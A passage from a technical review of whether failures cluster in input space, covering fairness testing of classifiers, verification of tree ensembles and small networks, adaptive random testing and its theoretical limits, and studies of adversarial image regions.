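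For each gender, the model has a decision boundary in the space of the other attributes, and the discriminatory inputs lie between the two boundaries. If the boundaries are parallel and a distance W apart, an applicant in the gap at distance u from one is at distance W − u from the other, and the smaller distance limits r. That distance is at most W/2, and it averages W/4 for an applicant at a random place in the gap. A model may be extremely robust for ordinary applicants, who are far from both boundaries, and still have a gap narrower than a single step.

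Udeshi and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that adversarial inputs, where a tiny crafted change flips the output, generally cover only a small fraction of the input space, and they expect the directed variants to move away from such areas when tests there find no discrimination. But although most inputs are robust, the ones between the boundaries may not be, since they are a tiny and unusual minority when failures are rare.

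### The linear case

A linear model shows how much the width of the gap matters. Let the score be w·x + a·g, where x lists the unprotected attributes, w·x is their weighted sum, g is 0 for one gender and 1 for the other, and a is positive. The model approves applicants whose score is above zero, so it approves those with g = 1 if w·x is above −a, and those with g = 0 only if w·x is above 0. Changing only g therefore changes the decision when w·x lies between −a and 0, which is a slab between two parallel planes.

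A step in attribute j changes w·x by its weight w_j. A step from a random point in the slab stays inside with probability 1 − |w_j|/a, or never if |w_j| exceeds a. With a = 0.5, a step that changes w·x by 0.1 lands on another failure 80% of the time, and one that changes it by 0.6 never does.

The local failure rate λ is the average of these probabilities over the attributes. Suppose five real-valued attributes have weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and w·x is spread evenly over a range of 50.

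| Effect of gender, a | Failure rate θ | Local failure rate λ | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 86% | 21.5 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 48% | 48 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 28% | 56 |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 13% | 44 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0% | 0 |

As the slab gets thinner, λ falls steadily. At first θ falls faster, so the lift rises, but then the lift drops sharply. At a = 0.1 every single-step neighbour of a failure passes, so testing those neighbours is worse than drawing inputs at random. A thin slab could explain why the plain SVM in the Aequitas experiment had both the lowest failure rate of the six classifiers and the lowest share of failures near its seeds.

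Even at a = 0.1 the failures are not isolated. If the tester raises one of the attributes with weight 0.1 by a step and lowers the other by the same amount, w·x doesn't change, so the new input is certain to fail. A search that makes such paired moves can go far through the slab. For the same model and the same failures, the lift is therefore zero under one definition of a neighbour and large under another. The local phase of ADF, the gradient-based tool, uses this shape by choosing changes that barely affect either output.

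### What many dimensions change

In a model with many inputs, the effects of a random change mostly cancel out, because some of its components raise the score and others lower it. If the score is linear and has d inputs, a random change of length r typically moves it by about r‖w‖/√d, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. A change of the same length in the direction of w moves it by r‖w‖. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784 and √d is 28, so a change in the direction of w moves the score about 28 times as far as a typical random one.

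If a failure's score exceeds the limit by m, the nearest passing input is at distance m/‖w‖. A random change 14 times that long escapes the failure region only if it goes at least two standard deviations toward the passing side, so about 98% of random neighbours at that distance still fail. A tester who measures λ by adding random noise will therefore see a large, solid failure region, even though a deliberately chosen change would reach a passing input at one-fourteenth of that distance.

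A passing picture can also have a failure very close to it that random noise will almost never hit, so attackers compute their changes rather than choosing them at random. The lift for random neighbours is therefore a poor measure of how close failures are to passing inputs.

Tabular models show much less of this effect. With 12 attributes, √d is only about 3.5, and that assumes the attributes have similar weights. If one attribute dominates the score, a single step in it can cross the whole gap.

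### Boxes in trees and forests

A decision tree compares one attribute at a time with a threshold, and gives the same output for every input that ends at the same leaf. The inputs that reach a leaf therefore form a box, defined by a range of values for each attribute. The slope argument is of little use here because the output can jump at a threshold, but inside each box the output is constant.

For a single tree, the sizes of the boxes set a lower bound on λ. The two versions of an applicant follow the same path until the tree tests gender, so they can get different decisions only if both paths include that test. If no path has more than four tests, each path tests at most three other attributes, and the two paths together restrict at most six of the 12 unprotected attributes. The remaining attributes, at least six, are free, and changing a free attribute in a failure always gives another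 failure. A tester who starts from a failure and picks an unprotected attribute to change at random will therefore find another failure at least half the time, however rare failures are.

Suppose a failure requires each of three attributes to fall in one particular band out of ten, while the other nine attributes can take any value. Then θ is 0.1%, λ is 75% and the lift is 750. Failures in this tree are rare because several conditions must hold at once, whereas failures in the slab are rare because the gap is narrow, and a few steps are enough to cross it. Local search can therefore perform very differently on two models with the same failure rate.

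The floor weakens for deep trees, which can restrict every attribute, and for forests. A forest's output is guaranteed to be constant only where one box from each tree overlaps, so adding trees usually makes the pieces smaller. Neighbouring pieces often share a label and merge into larger regions, but this isn't guaranteed.

In *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022) used these boxes to prove where a model does not discriminate. They build partly on VoTE, which divides the input space into boxes with a constant prediction. Their analysis looks for pairs of boxes that have different predictions and overlap in every attribute except the sensitive ones, and adds both boxes to a list. Every discriminatory input is in a listed box, but the listed boxes also cover other inputs, because only the overlap between two boxes is certain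 to be discriminatory.

Subtracting the listed boxes from the input space would leave the part where the model is fair. But with d attributes, taking one box out of another can leave about d pieces, and in the worst case the number of pieces grows as d to the power of the number of boxes. Calzavara and colleagues instead build short conditions under which the model is provably fair, starting with the simplest and adding longer ones for as long as the user lets the program run. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) found VoTE practical for data with few attributes and models of up to 25 trees.

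A tester can use boxes even when the model is not a tree. AFT, the method in Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2024), *Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis*, fits decision trees that approximate the classifier and draws test inputs from their paths. It was 3.42 times as efficient at finding failures as ExpGA, an earlier black-box tool, but the failures it found were only 1.16 times as diverse.

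### Counting the pieces that fail

Proving that one discriminatory pair exists is hard for a large forest, and counting them all is harder. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents XCount, a tool for the counting problem. A forest's thresholds divide the input space into cells within which the model's score is constant. XCount counts the cells where moving only the sensitive attributes across at most a given number of thresholds shifts the score by more than a given amount.

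Their worked example has two trees and two attributes, with four thresholds that create nine cells. When the first attribute is the sensitive one, the limit is one threshold, and the minimum score shift is 80, two cells qualify. They are next to each other, with scores of −15 and 70.

Cells differ in size, so the failure rate is not simply two out of nine, or 22%. If both attributes ran from 0 to 10, the two cells would cover 8% of the domain. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. Checking such a rule would require weighting each cell by its size or by the number of real applicants in it.

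XCount takes one pair of settings for the sensitive attributes at a time, removes the branches that those settings rule out, and finds the cells where the two scores differ enough. This avoids building one enormous diagram of the whole forest. The same cell can turn up for several pairs, so XCount keeps a random sample of the cells found so far and uses it to estimate the size of the union. In the experiments, its parameters were chosen to give an estimate within 10% of the true count with 90% confidence.

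Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using forests of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. With limits of half an hour and 4 gigabytes of memory, XCount solved 1,552 problems, the best general-purpose counter solved 721, and the single-diagram method solved 153. XCount still left more than half of the problems unsolved, and many forests in use are bigger than these.

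### Exact regions in small neural networks

Many neural networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. As long as the same neurons are active, the network is a linear function of its input. The input space therefore divides into flat-sided pieces, and the slab calculation applies until a step crosses into another piece, where the linear function has different weights.

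*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to count every unsafe input. The program uses a verifier (a tool that can prove statements about a network) to check whether a box of inputs contains any unsafe inputs and, if so, whether it also contains safe ones. It halves any box that contains both and repeats the check until each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For a toy network with two input values, each recorded to two decimal places, 8,951 of the 10,201 inputs were unsafe, or 87.7%.

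The final boxes also show how clustered the failures are. The program ends with a few large unsafe boxes if the failures form a compact region, but has to keep cutting until it reaches single inputs if they are scattered. Slanted boundaries also require many small boxes. If each box is a hundredth as wide as the domain, following a slanted boundary takes on the order of 100 boxes with two input variables and 100 million with five.

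Exact counting quickly becomes impractical. It took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours. Marzari and colleagues therefore developed an approximate method. It repeatedly halves the input space and keeps one half at random until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly, then scales the result up.

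They applied it to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. One safety requirement, about distant and much slower aircraft, fails on 34 of the 45. For one of these networks, the method took four hours to place the failure rate between 2.35% and 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence. Uniform sampling takes far less computation to estimate the rate. If the true rate is about 3.5%, about 1,100 random draws would give an equally narrow interval at the same confidence. The reason to use exact methods is that they can map where the failures are and prove that a region has none.

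Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *DeepGemini*, try to prove that a network is fair across whole regions of its input space. They join two copies of the network that share every input except the sensitive ones, and use a verifier to check whether the copies can ever disagree within a region. If the verifier proves that they can't, the region is fair. Otherwise, the program splits the region and tries again. On networks trained to predict reoffending, with race as the sensitive attribute, it proved an average of 51.48% of the input space fair in half an hour, compared with 26.79% for Libra, an earlier tool. Much of the other 48.52% may be undecided rather than discriminatory.

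Xie and colleagues also tried to guide the splitting with information from inside the network. No method was consistently best, and they recommend starting with random splits.

### HyFair and its "discrimination clusters"

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool called HyFair. The clusters in the title are clusters of outputs. HyFair takes one person, varies only the protected attributes, and records the network's score for each version. It sorts the scores into bins 0.05 wide and counts the occupied bins. A person whose versions fall into 19 bins is "19-discriminant", which means the score depends heavily on protected attributes. All the versions share their unprotected attributes, so the count doesn't measure whether similar people also fail.

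HyFair combines proof with random search. It first writes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver either finds a discriminatory pair or proves that none exists. HyFair then searches at random from each pair for a person with more occupied bins. On one census network, it found an average of 2,245 discriminatory inputs per run, but only 3.8 of them reached the maximum of 19 bins, so severe cases can be very rare even where ordinary failures are common.

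Akash and colleagues compared HyFair's solver with Fairify, which uses the logic solver Z3. Z3 tended to return failures close together, nearly all in one region, while HyFair's solver returned failures from different regions, often at the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Because the networks were the same, the difference came from the solvers. A tester who finds a tight group of failures should therefore check whether the search method caused the grouping before concluding that failures cluster.

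Of the inputs generated by HyFair's random walks, 99.2% were discriminatory on one census network and only 0.4% on another. Calculating the lift for either network also requires the uniform failure rate for the same requirement. HyFair counts any score difference above 0.05 as a failure, which is a low threshold. If nearly every input in the domain fails, almost every input a walk generates will fail too, and the lift will be close to 1.

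HyFair also looks for conditions that the worst cases have in common. It samples 5,000 inputs around a severe case, labels the 5% with the most occupied bins as "high", and trains a decision tree to separate them from the rest. Each path through the tree defines a box in the space of unprotected attributes. One box for a census network contains people who work 39 to 64 hours a week, do not live with a spouse, have capital gains of at most $11,000, and meet other conditions.

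When Akash and colleagues made the original networks refuse any input inside these boxes, later searches usually found far fewer failures. On one census network the share of discriminatory inputs fell from 70.8% to 0.3%, though on another it rose from 53.3% to 68.6%. Large drops would occur if failures sat in a few compact boxes, but also if the boxes covered much of the domain, because refusing half of all inputs removes many failures even if they are scattered. The result therefore supports clustering only to the extent that the boxes are small.

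The certificates also need some caution. Akash and colleagues treat two of the bank-marketing networks as certified fair, but they report that Fairify found an average of 8.4 discriminatory inputs per run on one of them. If both tools check the same requirement, one of these results must be wrong.

### Failures with a common cause

Failures can also share a cause when the training data has a gap. Suppose a bank's records contain no young applicants with large savings. A model trained on those records has to extrapolate to such applicants, and its predictions may be poor for all of them. In tabular data, this gap covers a range of ages and a range of savings, so the failures it causes are close together in the raw input, where a local search can reach them.

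Image failures with the same cause may not lie close together. A classifier that has learned to recognize cows partly by the grass around them might fail on cows standing on beaches. It would fail on photographs of cows on two different beaches for the same reason, even though the photographs differ in almost every pixel. Adding slight noise to one photograph would probably produce more failures, but they would all be near-copies of that photograph and never the other one.

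Something similar can happen in tabular data. Udeshi and colleagues point out that a model that isn't given ethnicity may infer it from where people live. Its wrong refusals might then cluster in, say, districts 12, 47 and 80, which are many single steps apart if districts are coded by number.

These failures are close together in feature space, where distance depends on properties such as "beach in the background" or "mostly minority district". A tester can search this space using features from another model. If the features come from inside the model under test, a high lift is much less informative, because inputs with nearly the same internal features usually get the same output anyway.

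The number of failure regions is also a poor guide to the number of defects. One defect can produce hundreds of separate regions in pixel space, and one region in tabular data can combine failures from several defects. To find out which failures share a cause, a developer can remove the suspected cause, for example by adding photographs of cows on beaches to the training data, and see which failures disappear.

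## Does clustering help to find the first failure?

Local search needs a known failure as its seed, so the tester must find the first one some other way. Software engineers noticed that failures cluster in ordinary programs long before anyone tested classifiers for discrimination, and some tried to use this clustering to find the first failure sooner than uniform sampling would.

### Failure regions in hand-written programs

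In 1980 White and Cohen analysed numerical programs in which a condition was wrong, such as "less than 10" instead of "less than 12". A wrong condition sends a range of inputs down the wrong path, so the failures tend to form a connected region.

Ammann and Knight (1988), in *Data diversity*, examined the failure regions of a small sample of programs that make missile-launch decisions. They wanted software to recover from failures by retrying with a slightly different input that means the same thing. The retry can succeed only if the new input lies outside the failure region, so the size and shape of the regions mattered. They found the regions "locally continuous" at the resolution of their scan, which could have missed gaps smaller than its steps.

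Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied two Fortran programs that decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor. In earlier experiments with uniformly random inputs, the chance of a failure did not depend on how long the program had run without one. But when each input differed from the last by only a small random step, as sensor readings usually do, the chance of a failure fell the longer the program ran without one. The overall failure rate was about the same in both cases. Bishop suspected that the failures occupied compact regions of the input space, and that just after a program recovered, its inputs were still close to one of those regions.

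To check, he adapted the test programs to map 15 two-dimensional slices of the input space around a failure, varying two input variables in each slice and holding the others fixed. All 30 defects he analysed occupied contiguous regions, which were often angular and elongated. One defect caused a failure on only one in 10,000 uniformly sampled inputs, yet the program gave a wrong answer everywhere in some of its slices, because the defect depended on only one or two variables and those slices held them at failing values. The boxes in a decision tree have the same shape, narrow in a few attributes and unlimited in the rest.

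Every slice passes through a known failure, so the maps do not show whether the same defect also causes failures far away. Bishop expected that this could happen in complex programs. If a program performs a complicated calculation on its inputs before the faulty step, one range of bad intermediate values can correspond to several separate regions of the input space. He also acknowledged that his programs were fairly simple and that many of the defects were large and were caught during development. The faults that remain in software after release are probably smaller.

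A far larger collection of programs came from a programming competition website. Van der Meulen, Bishop and colleagues (2004), in *An exploration of software faults and failure behaviour in a large population*, analysed about 29,000 C programs written to a single specification. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, drew on more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems. He ran each selected program on a fixed set of inputs, usually 2,500 or 10,000, and recorded which inputs made it fail, so he could map failures without starting from a known one. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2013), in *Code Coverage of Adaptive Random Testing*, summarize the work on this collection as finding that most failure regions are contiguous.

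One of the competition problems gives the program two whole numbers, i and j. For each starting number between them, the program halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. It then reports the length of the longest sequence. In about 26% of the programs that van der Meulen analysed, the programmer had forgotten that i might be larger than j, so the program failed on nearly half of all inputs. Some programs (237, or 1.7%) gave the sequence that starts at 1 a length of 4 instead of 1, and 106 of these also mishandled inputs with i larger than j. The wrong length doesn't affect the result if the range includes 3, because the sequence from 3 has length 8, so a program with no other error fails only on the inputs (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1).

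If i and j both run from 1 to 100, those three inputs give a failure rate θ of 0.03%. The local failure rate λ is 56%, so the lift is more than 1,800. But a tester who draws uniformly will still need 3,333 tests on average to hit one of the three. A very high lift therefore doesn't make a first failure easy to find.

These programs run from tens to hundreds of lines, and van der Meulen draws no conclusions about larger ones.

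### Blocks, strips and points

In 1996 Chan and colleagues sorted failure patterns into three types. In a block pattern the failures fill a compact region, in a strip pattern they fill a long, narrow one, and in a point pattern they are spread over the domain without touching. Chan and colleagues argued that block and strip patterns are much more common than point patterns.

Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, give a short faulty program for each pattern, with two whole numbers X and Y as inputs. The block program returns X instead of 2X, but only when both inputs are between 1 and 9. The strip program checks whether Y is at most 0 instead of at most 1, so it fails whenever Y is 1. The point program subtracts Y from X instead of adding them, but only when both are multiples of 4. Suppose X and Y run from 0 to 99, and a neighbour of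 a pair (X, Y) differs from it by 1 in just one input.

| Pattern | Failures among 10,000 inputs | Failure rate θ | Local failure rate λ | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 81 | 0.81% | 89% | 110 |
| Strip | 100 | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Point | 600 | 6% | 0% | 0 |

The point pattern has the highest failure rate, so uniform sampling finds a failure there soonest, after 17 draws on average. A local search with single steps would then find no other failures next to the seed. With steps of four, it would land on another failure nearly every time.

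### Spreading the tests out

If failures form connected regions, passes usually do too. A tester who has seen only passes should then avoid testing close to them. Adaptive random testing (ART) puts this idea into practice. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, describe the original version, which works as follows:

1. Draw one input uniformly at random and test it.
2. Draw several candidates uniformly at random, usually ten, without testing them.
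3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest input already tested.
4. Test the candidate for which this distance is largest, and discard the others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a test fails or the budget runs out.

Suppose an attribute runs from 0 to 100, and tests at 20 and 70 have passed. The tester draws three candidates at 25, 50 and 95. Their distances to the nearest earlier test are 5, 20 and 25, so the tester runs the test at 95.

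ART and Aequitas, the local-search tool, rely on the same assumption but choose inputs in opposite ways. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023) state the assumption in *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*. They write that the neighbours of a failure will probably fail and the neighbours of a pass will probably pass. If so, a tester should choose inputs far from all previous tests until one fails, then search close to that failure.

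Testing near failures helps more than avoiding the neighbours of passes. In the loan example where the failures are packed into a block, moving to a neighbour of a failure raises the chance of another failure from 1% to 63%. A neighbour of a pass fails about 0.4% of the time, so avoiding it gains the tester about 0.6 percentage points. The actual benefit is even smaller, because an input has at most ten neighbours among 100,000 inputs, and a uniform draw would almost certainly miss them anyway. Avoiding the neighbours of passes only starts to help when the tester has run enough tests for the areas around them to cover much of the domain.

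Chen, Kuo and colleagues report that ART usually needed 30% to 50% fewer tests than uniform sampling to find the first failure in 12 numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors. Other researchers have spread the tests in different ways, such as drawing an exclusion zone around each earlier test or dividing the domain into parts. The largest improvement was around 50% for each of these methods.

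### Why the saving stops at about half

Until the first failure, every result is a pass. If a method chooses inputs using only pass/fail results, the tester could therefore have listed its choices up to that point in advance. This makes it possible to calculate how good the best list can be.

Suppose first that F failures are scattered at random among D inputs, and the tester never repeats an input. Whatever order the tester chooses, the F failures are equally likely to occupy any F positions in it. They divide the D − F passes into F + 1 runs: one before the first failure, one after the last, and one between each pair. By symmetry all the runs have the same average length, (D − F)/(F + 1). The first failure comes one test after the first run ends, so the expected number of tests is

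1 + (D − F)/(F + 1) = (D + 1)/(F + 1).

The order in which inputs are tested makes no difference, so no strategy can help. With 1,000 failures among 100,000 inputs, finding the first failure takes an average of 99.9 tests without repeats, compared with 100 for uniform draws that may repeat.

The small difference between 99.9 and 100 comes from avoiding repeats. *Is adaptive random testing really better than random testing* (2006) asks whether ART gains its advantage from even spreading or from generating fewer duplicates, and what happens when only one input fails. For a single failure, the formula gives (D + 1)/2, against D for draws with repeats, so avoiding repeats roughly halves the wait and spreading the tests out adds nothing. When many inputs fail, the first failure comes so early that repeats are rare and hardly matter.

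Now suppose the failures form one block with a share θ of the domain, and the block is equally likely to be anywhere. Ignoring the edges of the domain, each test rules out at most a share θ of the places where the block could be. After n tests, the chance of having hit it is therefore at most nθ. The expected wait is the sum, over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that n tests have all missed. If θ is 1/N, this sum is at least

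1 + (1 − 1/N) + (1 − 2/N) + … + 1/N = (N + 1)/2,

or about 1/(2θ). The tester can achieve this by placing tests on a grid exactly one block apart, so that one of them must hit the block. Uniform sampling takes 1/θ on average, so even ideal spacing gains no more than a factor of two.

Chen and Merkel (2008) derived the same limit in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*. As Chen, Kuo and colleagues describe the analysis, the tester knows the size, shape and orientation of the failure region but not its location. The limit is relative to uniform sampling that may repeat inputs, at the same failure rate. ART uses less information than this tester has and still gets close to the limit, so better ways of spreading the tests could improve on it only a little.

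A factor of two in the average does not mean that the chance of success doubles for every budget. For θ = 1%, the chances of at least one failure are:

| Tests | Uniform sampling | Ideal spacing, one block |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 50% |
| 95 | 61.5% | 95% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% |

Spacing tests evenly gains almost nothing when the budget is small. The gain is larger than average for a tester who wants a 95% chance of finding a failure, because ideal spacing needs 95 tests and uniform sampling needs 299. But ideal spacing requires a grid that fits the block exactly, and a real tester does not know the block's size.

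The limit of two also assumes a single block. Chen and Merkel's proof covers several regions too, but the possible reduction in tests is then smaller. Suppose m equal blocks lie in independent random places and together make up a share θ of the domain. Each test rules out at most a share θ/m of the places for any one block, so n tests miss all the blocks with probability at least (1 − nθ/m)^m. Summing this bound over n gives an expected wait of at least about m/((m + 1)θ). Ideal spacing therefore reduces the expected number of tests by at most a share of about 1/(m + 1), which is half for one block, a third for two, and 9% for ten. If every block is a single input, the formula for the wait becomes D/(F + 1), almost exactly the result for scattered failures.

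Real failure regions differ in size, and one large region can account for most of the failures. In *Distributing Test Cases More Evenly in Adaptive Random Testing*, Chen, Kuo and Liu (2008) list factors that determine how well ART performs, including the number of regions, their compactness and whether one region predominates. ART would have almost no advantage on a classifier with hundreds of small failure regions of similar size, even if the lift within each region were high.

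A tester can beat these limits only with some information about where the failures are. Testers of classifiers often have it, because most models output a score as well as a decision. ADF, the gradient-based tool, uses the gradient at each passing record to choose the next test. Neither limit applies to it, because it does not fix its tests in advance.

### Far apart in which attributes?

Some versions of ART test the edges of the domain more heavily than its centre, a problem the ideal grid avoids. In the example above, the candidate at 95 was chosen partly because it was near the end of the range, where there are no tests on the far side. Chen, Kuo and Liu found this bias in both the original version and the one that draws exclusion zones. In their simulations, which covered up to four inputs, the bias grew with the number of inputs and faded as tests accumulated. They observed that a strong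 edge bias always accompanied poor failure detection, and they developed new versions that counteract the bias and find failures sooner.

This is probably partly because large regions are more likely to cover the centre. A block five bands wide in an attribute with ten bands has six possible positions. Five of those cover the fifth band, and only one covers the first. The calculation above ignored edges, but they matter for a block this wide, and a tester who knows the block's width should begin near the middle.

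Irrelevant attributes are another problem for ART. Suppose a loan classifier has 12 unprotected attributes and its failures depend on three of them. Two applicants who differ widely in the other nine count as far apart even if they match in those three, so ART may run what is effectively the same test many times. The tester cannot know which attributes matter before seeing a failure. The reactor defect that depended on one or two inputs would have caused the same problem.

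Distance also needs a definition when the inputs are not numbers. Chen, Kuo and colleagues suggest describing inputs by categories that should affect the program's behaviour, and counting the categories in which two inputs differ. In their example of a program that recognizes coloured objects, a small red cube and a small red sphere differ in one category, shape. A small light-red cube and a small deep-red cube have a distance of zero, because the program responds to the base colour and ignores the shade. The method requires the tester to know which differences the program responds to. A programmer may be able to find these in a specification, but nobody has written them down for a trained classifier.

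### The price of computing distances

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, made the most extensive case against ART. They objected that all the earlier evidence came from simulations or from case studies with unreasonably high failure rates. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 mutated programs, which contain small deliberate errors. Once they counted the time spent computing distances, ART was highly inefficient even on trivial problems. On a standard program that classifies triangles, uniform sampling found failures in a few milliseconds, while ART took prohibitively long.

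The rarer failures are, the more distances ART has to calculate for each test it saves. The original algorithm compares each of ten candidates with every earlier test, so a run of n tests needs about 5n² distance calculations. Suppose the failure rate θ is 1 in 1,000, and ART finds the first failure at test 500 where uniform sampling would have needed 1,000. ART has then calculated about 1.25 million distances to save 500 tests, or 2,500 for each test saved. If θ is one in a million and ART again halves the number of tests needed, it calculates 2.5 million distances for each test saved. An experiment with common failures therefore makes ART look much more efficient than it would be in a search for rare ones.

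Arcuri and Briand also compared the methods at a small, fixed number of tests, ignoring the time needed to compute distances. ART was only slightly more likely to find a failure. This is expected from the limits above, because at θ = 1% even ideal spacing raises the chance of finding a failure in the first ten tests by less than half a percentage point over uniform sampling.

Supporters of ART have mostly responded by reducing the computation needed for distance calculations. One method, forgetting, compares candidates only with a fixed number of recent tests. If the program keeps the last 100 tests and draws ten candidates, each new test requires 1,000 distance calculations, however long the run. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2013) cite earlier studies in which forgetting did not significantly reduce effectiveness, but Huang and colleagues argue that it sacrifices some ability to find faults.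 The loss should be worst for very rare failures, because a search that keeps only 100 tests can return to places it tried thousands of tests earlier.

Another remedy keeps all the earlier tests but stores them in a tree, to find the nearest one without checking every distance. This becomes slow when inputs have many attributes. LSH-ART, a version by Huang and colleagues, accepts an approximate nearest neighbour instead. It multiplies an input's attribute values by random weights, adds up the results and rounds the total to get a bucket number. Inputs that are close together tend to land in the same bucket, so LSH-ART compares each candidate only with the tests in its own bucket. In simulations and experiments on more than 30 programs, it found failures about as well as the original method, generally with less computation, and the advantage was clearest when inputs had many attributes.

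These improvements at least partly answer the complaint about running time. They cannot raise the twofold limit, because faster distance calculations add no information about where the failures are. ART makes most sense when each test takes a lot of work, for example when a person has to label every generated picture. A few thousand distance calculations then take far less time than the labelling they save, but ART will at best save about half the labels, and only if most of the failures lie in one region.

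## Do the failures of neural networks lie close together?

The hand-written programs in these experiments mostly took a few numbers as input, so it was clear which inputs were neighbours. This is less clear for a neural network that classifies photographs, because each photograph consists of thousands of numbers. Researchers have looked for clusters of failures in these networks by comparing pixel values or visual features, and in other networks by comparing simulator settings. Each result holds only for the measure of distance used.

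### Adversarial images: pockets or broad regions?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2014) drew attention to adversarial images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimizer to find changes that people could hardly see but that made a network give the wrong label. Random noise was far less effective. Even when it was about 16 times as strong and made handwritten digits almost unreadable, a network still labelled half of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images lie in "pockets" that random sampling hardly ever hits, even though nearly every picture has one close by. If the pockets were tiny, a random step from an adversarial image would usually land on an image the network labels correctly, and local search would be useless.

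Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found instead that failures formed one long stretch along a line of increasingly altered pictures. They calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's error, then moved every pixel that way by the same amount. Once the amount was large enough, the network misclassified the picture at almost every larger amount they tried.

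Tabacof and Valle (2016), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested the area around adversarial digits and photographs in random directions instead of along one line. They added noise of various strengths and checked whether the label stayed wrong, which comes close to measuring the local failure rate λ in pixel space. They found that adversarial images occupy large regions, which fits the earlier calculation for models with many inputs.

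One can also count the directions in which such a region extends. Suppose the score is linear near a picture, and the shortest change that causes an error has length D. A change of length r in another direction causes an error only if the cosine of its angle to the shortest change is at least D/r. For a set of mutually perpendicular directions, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so changes of length r can cause errors in at most (r/D)² of those directions. If the tester allows changes three times as long as the shortest, the maximum is nine directions.

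In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) searched trained networks for such directions and estimated that adversarial images fill a contiguous space of about 25 dimensions. That is many dimensions for a pocket of failures, but few compared with the 784 pixels of a digit image. They also found that two models trained for the same task share a significant part of this space. A tester could therefore use one model's failures as starting points when searching for another's.

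*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connects adversarial images to ordinary errors. Suppose a tester adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and the network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy pictures. If the errors lie beyond a flat boundary, that boundary is zσ away from the original picture, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, z is 2.33 and the distance is 0.23. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. The nearest error is therefore about 170 times closer to the original than a typical noisy picture. A network with a 1% error rate under noise will have adversarial images even without special pockets of errors.

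This calculation also shows why the closeness of errors to ordinary pictures is not evidence of clustering. For a given μ, errors are as far as possible from a typical noisy picture when their boundary is flat, and scattered errors would be closer. Ford and colleagues found that the measured distances for image classifiers roughly matched the flat-boundary prediction, which suggests one large region of errors near each picture. The match is not conclusive, because an attack may miss the nearest error and so overstate the distance.

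These older experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Later work has added more about the causes of failures and new targets for attack than about the shape of the failure regions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have neurons, which makes the features interfere with one another. Their evidence comes from toy models and one image network. Attacks now also target world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to a series of actions. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, cite attacks from 2026 that tamper with the physical conditions fed into such a model or change how it ranks possible futures.

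Adversarial regions are weak evidence about natural errors, because a tester who samples real photographs will almost never draw one from such a region. A high λ around an adversarial image doesn't show whether the classifier also fails on photographs similar to one it misclassifies.

### Grouping natural errors by their features

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) grouped the images that a network got wrong to count how many different faults a test set exposes. They ran each image through VGG-16, a separate network trained on a large photograph collection, to get 512 numbers describing features such as shapes and colours. They added two numbers for the correct label and the wrong one. They then used UMAP to compress these 514 numbers into fewer, and HDBSCAN to mark dense areas as clusters and leave out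 isolated images.

For ResNet20, a network trained on small colour pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks (the CIFAR-10 dataset), clustering 3,575 errors produced 177 clusters. Across six combinations of network and dataset, only 3% to 9% of the errors in the test data belonged to no cluster.

The clusters that Aghababaeyan and colleagues found are weaker evidence than they appear that failures lie close together. The researchers tried many settings and kept those that gave the tightest and best-separated clusters, and one UMAP setting controls how closely points are packed. Photographs also form groups whether or not a network fails on them, since pictures of cats resemble each other. A random sample of correctly classified images would probably form clusters too.

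Their retraining experiment is more informative. They took one cluster, added a random 85% of its images to the original training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. They repeated this five times for each of the ten largest clusters. The original network had misclassified all of these images. The retrained ResNet20 classified 69% of the held-out images correctly on average, but only 29.8% of the images in other clusters. For a 12-layer network on the same dataset, the figures were 66.64% and 27.74%.

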